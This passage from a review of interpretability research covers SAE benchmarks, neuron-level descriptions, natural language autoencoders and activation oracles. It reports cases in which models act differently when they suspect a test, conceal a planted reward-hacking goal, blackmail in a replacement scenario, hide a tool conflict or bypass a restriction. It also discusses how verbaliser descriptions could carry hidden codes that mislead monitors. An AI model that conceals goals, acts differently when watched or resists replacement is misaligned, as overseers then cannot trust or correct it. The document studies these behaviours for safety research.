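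Logistic regression probes, which learn from labelled examples, reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. So the activations contain enough information to detect these features almost perfectly, and the SAEs don't extract all of it. The comparison isn't quite fair to the SAEs, which have no labels and have to represent 16,384 features with a quarter as many latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose to have fewer latents than features because SAEs for language models are probably also too small for the number of features.

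Korznikov and colleagues used a different artificial data set, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active at once. They gave the SAEs the right number of latents and level of sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to be true in language models, all four SAE designs reached the same explained variance, about 71%, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

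The SAEs had learned almost exclusively the most common features. Korznikov and colleagues drew the features' frequencies from a range between about one in 300,000 and one in 16, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. With those frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of all the times any feature is active, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing the other features. A safety researcher looking for a rare feature, such as one for deliberate deception, would need the features that the SAE misses.

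The figure of 7 to 9% shouldn't be read as an estimate for real SAEs. With 3,200 random directions in only 100 dimensions, the typical feature has a similarity of 0.35 to 0.4 with its nearest neighbour, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench, which makes recovery much harder. Rare features were also not the only cause of poor recovery. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK, a closely related design, found only 3 of the 3,200 with a similarity above 0.8, even though it still explained about 67% of the variance.

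### Auditing the benchmark

SAEBench's scores are supposed to catch what reconstruction misses. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested six of them in three ways. Two have not come up yet:

- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR).** Researchers train a probe on biased examples, such as a set in which all the doctors are men. They ablate the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the probe's bias disappears.
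- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP).** Researchers train a separate probe for each of several professions. They ablate the latents that do most damage to one probe and measure how much more it suffers than the others.

The first audit ran every test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. Since the SAE didn't change, any variation in the scores was noise. If s is the standard deviation across the runs, the scores of two SAEs, each tested once, have to differ by about 3.93s before the difference is reliable at the 95% level.

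| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing on 113 data sets, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing on 5 data sets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself.

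The second audit followed SAEs through training, on the assumption that a good score should rise as an SAE learns. With 500 latents ablated, both SCR and TPP fell instead. At the usual setting of 10 latents, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs. Chanin also trained four slightly different versions of a Matryoshka SAE, each with three random seeds. Only seven of 34 measures separated the versions with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different version ranked first for each seed, so someone who trained each version once would have picked the "best" design largely by chance.

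In the third audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and checked whether their scores ranked them in the same order as MCC did. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse. As a control, some tests used features too rare for an SAE of this size to be expected to learn, so scores on those features shouldn't track the SAE's quality. The columns give the number of latents the test used, with the number for probing first.

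| Score | 1 or 10 | 4 or 100 | 16 or 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, combinations of common and rare features | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Sparse probing, single rare features (control) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features (control) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, common features | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

With only 35 SAEs, a correlation between about −0.33 and 0.33 could easily be due to chance. Sparse probing passes the test and its control. TPP tracks quality better on the features it shouldn't track than on those it should. SCR looks acceptable with 10 latents, but it scored 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true features. With 500 latents, better SAEs tended to get lower SCR scores.

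Chanin recommends abandoning SCR and TPP, and the case is strong because both also fail on a real language model. The most reliable score overall was the version of sparse probing with 113 data sets. The artificial test supports sparse probing in general, not this version in particular, and it also exposed a weakness. When Chanin used 16 latents to detect single common features, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 despite a mediocre MCC of 0.56 to 0.79, so the score can't guide researchers towards better SAEs.

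The third audit excluded RAVEL and automated interpretation because artificial features have no names and no language model reads them. Both gave fairly consistent results on repeated runs, but that doesn't show that they measure the right thing.

### Dictionaries that are partly random

Korznikov and colleagues tested these remaining scores with a null model. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, they trained SAEs in which one component was wholly or partly random:

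- A frozen decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value. Training can still change when the latent is active.
- A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but its cosine similarity with its random start must stay at 0.8 or more.
- A frozen encoder fixes at random what each latent responds to. Training can change only its threshold and its direction.

The partly random SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. If high scores were proof that an SAE had learned real features, the ordinary SAEs should have scored far higher.

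The near-match on automated interpretation comes from the soft-frozen SAE, whose latents are only partly random. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, a random start is nearly perpendicular to almost any given direction, so a soft-frozen latent can move a long way towards a real feature. The automated interpretation score also depends only on when a latent is active, which depends on the encoder, and the soft-frozen SAE trains its encoder freely. The SAE with a frozen encoder is a better control for this score. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, so the score reflects something that ordinary SAEs learn.

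The more severe baselines also did worse on other tests. For one SAE design, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 with a frozen decoder and to 0.60 with a frozen encoder. RAVEL scores fell from 0.72–0.74 to about 0.6. Both measures can therefore be used to distinguish a trained SAE from a mostly random one, but not from a soft-frozen one.

Sparse probing is the worst at distinguishing trained SAEs from random ones. Using a single latent, a completely random set of directions scored 0.70, the same as the ordinary SAE, and an SAE with a frozen encoder scored 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the dictionary is so large, at 73,728 latents, that some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Although sparse probing ranked the artificial SAEs best, its score can still be high when much of an SAE is random. It may be useful for comparing two SAEs of the same size, but a high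 score is poor evidence that either has found the network's features.

Another control randomizes the network instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained ordinary SAEs on transformers with random weights. Automated interpretation gave the latents scores similar to those for trained transformers, probably for the same reason that a probe could predict sentiment from a random BERT model: the latents reflect properties of the text. A latent's description can be accurate but describe only the text, and the score can't distinguish this from a description of something the network learned in training.

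### Replies, and the limits of artificial data

None of these studies concludes that researchers should give up on SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, and argue that a new design would provide better evidence of real features if it clearly beat their baselines. Chanin thinks benchmarks can be improved, mainly by using a larger and more varied collection of data sets and by replacing random choices of latents with reproducible ones.

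In SynthSAEBench, every feature is a single direction by construction, and SAEs still mix features together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this result to answer a common defence of SAEs, that they do badly on language models because features there aren't really single directions. The result shows that the defence can't be the whole explanation, but it may still be partly right, because language models could have features that aren't single directions while SAEs also mix up the ones that are. The networks that learned modular addition, for instance, placed numbers around a circle, which no single direction captures.

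The artificial data also depend on choices that nobody can check. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that their features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, but the true number of features in such a model is unknown. These choices can affect whether a score looks reliable. Across reasonable variations of the artificial data, the correlation between SCR at its usual setting and MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Still, the artificial data reproduce several patterns seen in real SAEs, including the good features and poor reconstruction of Matryoshka SAEs.

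These activations are also limited because no network produced them or uses them. They can test whether an SAE finds the directions that went into a vector, but not whether a direction in a real model affects what the model does next.

### The case for going back to neurons

Late in 2026, several researchers argued that the field had been too quick to replace neurons with learned dictionaries. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. MIB had found no advantage for SAE features over single entries of an activation vector. Neurons are attractive because they are part of the original network, so they can't be artefacts of a second one. But a description of a neuron needs the same checks as a description of an SAE feature.

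In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has two. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criterion have all changed since then, so the two figures don't show how much cleaner networks have become.

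The criterion leaves a lot of room for judgement. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", and counts related offshoots like these as part of one job. Neurons may well develop this way, but a person or a language model can find a connection between almost any two topics after seeing them together. To interpret the 90% figure, one would want to give the same judges random directions from the same layer, or passages taken from several different neurons, and see how often they also find one main job. Cammarata treats the figure as a rough pointer and says it depends on the threshold below which one ignores activations.

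A companion paper from Goodfire has more precise tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a component called a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, the experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, which the researchers tested in three ways:

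- A judge used a description to tell whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- A model predicted a neuron's value token by token where it was strongly active. The predicted values undid 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron.
- An agent used a description to write new text, which made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

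The first result is the weakest because it uses random text as the comparison, and on that comparison "legal text" scored 99% for a latent that responds only to "plaintiff". The second is much harder to achieve with a vague description, because the prediction has to be right for each token and close enough for the model to use. The third shows that the description captures something that drives the neuron, but it doesn't show that the description covers everything that does.

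The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. To keep their loss within the same 2.9%, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token, but the number of neurons still rose. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number grew from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each of those neurons has a clear description, a person can't read a 286,000-part explanation for a single token.

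The same study found a possible confound in mixture-of-experts models. A neuron in an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends to that expert. If the router sends mostly computer code to one expert, every neuron in it will look like a specialist in code. In two models, grouping tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made neurons look almost as selective. This check has not yet covered the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

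### What a neuron adds to the output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at a neuron's effect instead of the texts that activate it. An MLP neuron adds one fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so it can have the same effect on unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

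In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is a narrower result than showing that each neuron has one meaning. A neuron's vector never changes, so its contribution can vary only in size and sign, which guarantees some consistency. A neuron can still fire on unrelated texts, as researchers have long observed and the "John" neuron shows. Whether that neuron counts as having one meaning depends on whether a researcher wants to know what activates it or what it does.

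Practical tests provide a baseline that doesn't depend on this choice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with selected neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

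### Descriptions that change with the data

A description of a neuron can be convincing on one collection of texts and fail on another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT. A neuron's top sentences from one collection often seemed to share a simple theme, but its top sentences from another suggested a different theme. The researchers attributed this partly to each collection covering only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. If a neuron responds to a complicated pattern, a collection of questions and a collection of novels will each contain only part of it.

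This matters for the 2026 claims because the illusion arises when descriptions are based on a neuron's strongest activations in one collection of texts. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. That is a good reason to concentrate on strong activations, but which activations are strong depends on the texts.

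Another pseudonymous writer, testingthewaters, asks which prompts the Goodfire results come from in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026). The writer suggests trying patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, as well as gibberish, system prompts and jailbreak attempts. The writer also proposes checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than a simple baseline, just reading the prompt. A similar test for a single neuron would be to write its description from one kind of text and count hits and false alarms on another, with near misses among the passages where the neuron is inactive.

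## Can a claim about what a model believes be checked?

Researchers can test a neuron's description on new text by recording when the neuron is active, but they can't record a belief. One of Anthropic's safety tests measures whether Claude Opus 4.6 will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is about to replace it and is having an affair. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a run in which the model did not blackmail him and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. The researchers nevertheless found signs in its activations that it suspected it was being tested.

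A model's behaviour can't confirm a claim about what it believes. In a test, a model that would never blackmail anyone acts just like one that behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested. The model's written reasoning isn't reliable evidence either. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* uses probes to show that models sometimes keep writing out reasoning when they already have their final answer, so the text need not reflect how they reached it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model asked afterwards might only then work out that it was in a test, because it can see the whole conversation, and that it might not answer honestly.

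### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), uses two modified copies of the model under study. The activation verbaliser receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a description of it in four or five short passages. The activation reconstructor receives only this description and calculates an activation from it. Training minimises the average of

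‖h − R(z)‖²,

where h is the original activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which a smaller error earns a higher reward. The score is explained variance, as for SAEs, and NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require readable English, and in early experiments some descriptions degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. A penalty then kept the verbaliser close to the style of these summaries. These two measures make the descriptions readable, and the first means that the descriptions start out as one model's guesses about another.

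### Why a false description can reconstruct well

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will interpret a description correctly. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "test" wherever it should write "real user", and vice versa, and the reconstructor switched the words back before reconstructing. The reconstructions would be just as good, but readers would conclude the opposite of the truth.

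Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French lowered explained variance only slightly. This is good evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording, but a consistent false meaning would also survive paraphrasing. Denamganaï used a better test for private conventions, replacing the reconstructor with one that came from another model's NLA and had never trained with this verbaliser. The replacement did no worse at reading descriptions from the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. For Gemma-3-12B, the original reconstructor had some advantage, so it may share private conventions with its verbaliser.

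A description can also mislead without any code. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives the example of a state that is active on words like "sorry" but is described as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to identify the activation from the description's mention of "sorry" alone, so the part about softening bad news could be wrong without lowering the score.

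*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tested how much falsehood the training objective allows. The study trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's honest guesses and the other from statements Claude had deliberately made false. Another Claude model then judged which claims were plausible given the text.

| Starting descriptions | Explained variance after training | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after |
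|---|---|---|---|
| Honest guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstruct activations almost equally well, although one produces about ten times as many plausible claims. Training even made the honest NLA's claims less plausible. A small amount of truth may account for most of the reconstruction, because Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to write falsehoods. An NLA trained only on the passage about that last word still reached a reconstruction score of 0.67.

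A high score on varied text is also weak evidence that an NLA captures fine distinctions. In *Can Activation Verbalizers Surface an Internal Chain of Thought?*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) changed one price in a maths problem and tried to reconstruct the activation for each version. All three publicly available NLAs they tested had an explained variance below zero, meaning that they did worse than always returning the average across versions.

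### Checking descriptions against known facts

Claims about the text the model was reading are the easiest to check, because that text is on record. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract such claims from the Opus 4.6 natural language autoencoder's descriptions and judge them. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of claims about the text's theme were right, compared with 28% of those that named a person or thing and 24% of those that gave a detail such as a quotation.

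The false claims were usually related to the text. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

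Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, substantially reduced false claims about the text by adding a short final training phase that rewarded statements Claude judged accurate. When they rewarded accuracy throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The reward doesn't cover claims Claude can't check, including those about the model's inner state. After this training, a low rate of false claims about the text may therefore be a less reliable guide to how far to trust the claims that Claude can't check.

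Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used five tests designed so that the right answers were known. In one, as Bazzani and Mossing describe it, a model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marks either the correct answer every time or a wrong answer every time. The descriptions should reveal which kind of answer the square marks. Scores on the five tests improved during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the Opus 4.6 NLA's score rose from 83% to 86%.

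A language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so they can't show that NLAs reveal anything hidden. Bazzani and Mossing therefore looked for facts that Qwen3-8B couldn't reliably report from a text, such as the writer's native language. Qwen was nearly always more accurate when it read NLA descriptions instead of the text. This suggests that the descriptions draw out information the model has but doesn't normally express. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the information was not hidden from every reader.

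Another of Bazzani and Mossing's tests comes closer to checking a belief. The tool for looking up a piece of information is broken, and Qwen invents an answer without saying so. Some descriptions of the invented passage contained phrases such as "mock license records", and the same procedure wrongly flagged only about 1% of honest transcripts. The researchers know that Qwen invented the answer, but they have no independent evidence that it represented the answer as invented. The results also varied so much between training runs that they did not use them to compare NLAs.

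### Changing a description to change behaviour

If a description captures something the model uses, editing the description should have a predictable effect on the model's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to continue a rhyme that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had already planned its next rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They rescaled the difference between the two results and added it to the model's activation at the end of the line as a steering vector. The edit worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" about equally common. Some of the resulting lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

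The edit inserts the word "mouse", so the vector might simply make that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewards even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised. The resulting vector made odd answers much more common, and more so than a random vector did, while every answer was still a number. However, the model's tendency to give even numbers depended on details of the prompt and sampling settings, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

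Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited vector affects the choice but doubt that this identifies a belief about rewards. The vector might act like a new instruction. It could do this even if the original description were wrong, because Δ depends on two texts and the activation affects it only through the first. A useful control is to make the same kind of edit to a description from another case. Hu and Greenblatt did this for a maths problem that Gemma got wrong. Editing the apparent mistake out of the description could make Gemma give the right answer, but an analogous vector from a different problem also worked 17% of the time.

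Agreement with other methods can be stronger evidence when those methods don't rely on the description. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and NLA descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph, which estimates how features affect an output, supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception as the model gave its answer, but the graph doesn't confirm that.

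### Measuring suspicion of a test

To measure whether Opus 4.6 suspected a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of its responses and had the NLA describe the activations. A language model graded each description for signs that Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. One positive description was enough to flag the transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97%.

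That agreement shows that the grader reads descriptions much as people do, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are true. It also doesn't directly give an error rate for transcripts, because each transcript has 50 chances to be flagged. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary descriptions, independently of one another, it would flag 78% of ordinary transcripts. In fact, it flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, Claude Code.

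The researchers then tried three changes that should affect how strongly the model suspects a test:

- **Real use instead of tests.** The measure flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its text. Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, gives a rate of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems.
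- **Steering.** The researchers added or subtracted a test-awareness vector, made from a pair of prompts much like the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On all six evaluations they tried, adding it raised the measure and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote questions from 11 evaluations, for instance turning a chemistry exam question into a request from someone who had just made the compound. The measure fell or stayed the same every time, though several of the differences were within noise.

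The 5% threshold is based on Claude Code transcripts, of which the measure flagged 4%. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14%, so a result slightly above 5% means little. The measure also found less suspicion on the blackmail test than the model expressed in writing, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response of thousands. Even descriptions of tokens right next to an explicit mention of the test did not show suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, since a rate of 20% does not mean that the model is 20% confident.

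### A belief or the look of a test

We would expect all three results if the model suspected it was being tested, but Šekrst and Geld point out that they would also occur if the activations tracked artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark. Real conversations and the rewritten questions both look less like tests. A steering vector made from a prompt about testing could also make the descriptions mention testing without changing what the model believes.

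The two flagged Claude Code transcripts support this concern, because both were conversations about designing evaluations. The measure apparently responded to the topic. A better experiment would separate the look of a test from the evidence that it is one:

| Prompt | Prediction if the measure tracks belief | Prediction if it tracks appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Exam question, with convincing evidence that a real student needs help | Low | High |
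| Ordinary request, with convincing evidence that it is a test | High | Low |

Even a clear result would not show whether the model acts on what it represents. If it does, removing the suspicion should change the model's behaviour more in transcripts that the NLA flags than in the others.

Šekrst and Geld propose treating the rate of false statements about the text as a lower bound on the chance that an uncheckable claim is wrong. By that rule, even a claim about a theme would have at least a 36% chance of being false. This is a sensible warning for someone reading one description, though nobody knows whether NLAs are less accurate about a model's processing than about its text.

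Comparing many transcripts reduces the problem only if invented claims are equally common in both groups. They may not be, because the claims NLAs invent tend to fit the text. When there are signs of an exam question, an NLA may be more likely to invent a remark about an evaluation, even if the model didn't believe it was being evaluated. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that Opus 4.6 represents something related to tests without mentioning it, but much weaker evidence that this is a belief about its own situation.

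### An audit with a planted answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried NLAs on the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit errors in reward models. The model concealed this goal, but the researchers knew what it was. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could find the goal with an NLA and without access to any training data. SAEs did not reliably help. When agents could search the documents used to plant the goal, without the later training data to distract them, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing.

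This is the best evidence that NLAs can reveal information a model won't include in its answers. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had learned from the same documents. When it named the invented study that describes the errors, the name might have come from that training instead of the activation. Giving it activations from a model that never saw those documents would help distinguish these sources. The difference hardly matters to an auditor who only needs a lead, but it matters for a claim about what the activation contains.

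The result also depended on the layer. Descriptions from an NLA for a later layer mentioned some of the model's particular habits but not reward models, so a description that omits a goal doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a language model to answer questions about activations. They use training questions with known answers, for example what a hidden system prompt contained, whether a statement is true, or which words came before or after the activation. Unlike NLAs, oracles are rewarded directly for accuracy, but only on questions that researchers can already answer. For ordinary transcripts, nobody can supply the correct answer to "Does the model think this is a test?"

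The researchers tested oracles on models trained to keep secrets. When the secret was a word the model hinted at but never used, the oracle found it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On a task with hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. But the oracles were often wrong, and they gave answers even when they had little information. A question can also suggest its own answer, which is less of a risk with an NLA because it isn't asked specific questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording could raise or lower scores by 10 percentage points.

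*Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle could barely predict whether a model was about to answer A or B (AUROC 0.55). It did better at predicting nearby words in a model's reasoning, where it beat a language model given the same words. In a test on censored topics, the oracle answered more readily without activations, so some of its answers probably came from its own training.

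Hu and Greenblatt found a similar problem with maths. An oracle given activations from the text of a problem could write fluent reasoning that led to the right answer, about as often when the model itself had got the problem badly wrong as when it hadn't. NLAs were also unreliable. On the 123 easiest problems, descriptions for Gemma contained hints of suitable reasoning before 76% of its correct answers but only 14% of its wrong ones. As a control, Hu and Greenblatt had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent descriptions from the problem alone. The best of ten invented descriptions reconstructed the activation as well as the real one did, so the reasoning in an NLA's description may be a guess based on the problem.

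### Whether descriptions reveal causes

Denamganaï tested how well a reader could tell true accounts of a conversation from false ones that changed one or two claims. The score is the reader's improvement over a baseline, divided by the largest improvement possible. The baseline is the reader's result with evidence from the wrong conversation. If the baseline is 0.56 and the right evidence raises the result to 0.615, the score is 0.055/0.44, or about 12%. Given NLA descriptions, a language model scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. Given the transcript, it scored 92 to 100%. Given an activation oracle's answer to a general request, it scored 19% for Gemma.

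The transcript has an obvious advantage for questions about the conversation, so Denamganaï also asked whether a hint had caused a model's answer. The transcript doesn't settle this, but a second run without the hint does. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether the hint had caused the answer, yet the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing made little progress on a similar test and suggested that activations might contain little information about what caused an answer. Denamganaï's probe result is evidence against that explanation, at least for the two models Denamganaï studied. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, jaisood likewise found that descriptions can mention an influence without reporting whether it changed the outcome.

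The broadest test so far, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), covers behaviours that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found unexpected behaviours in ordinary transcripts, edited the prompts and measured what changed over 30 new responses. Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with an NLA, an activation oracle or an SAE than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually described both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never included the causal link between them.

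Most of these behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, so the tools might still help with more sophisticated ones. But claims about belief often imply a prediction of the same kind. If a model bypassed a restriction because it "viewed the bypass as legitimate", it should stop once it has clear evidence that the bypass is forbidden. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues recommend testing such predictions by changing the prompt or the activations. AISI did this by changing the prompt when it replayed the Mythos 5 incident.
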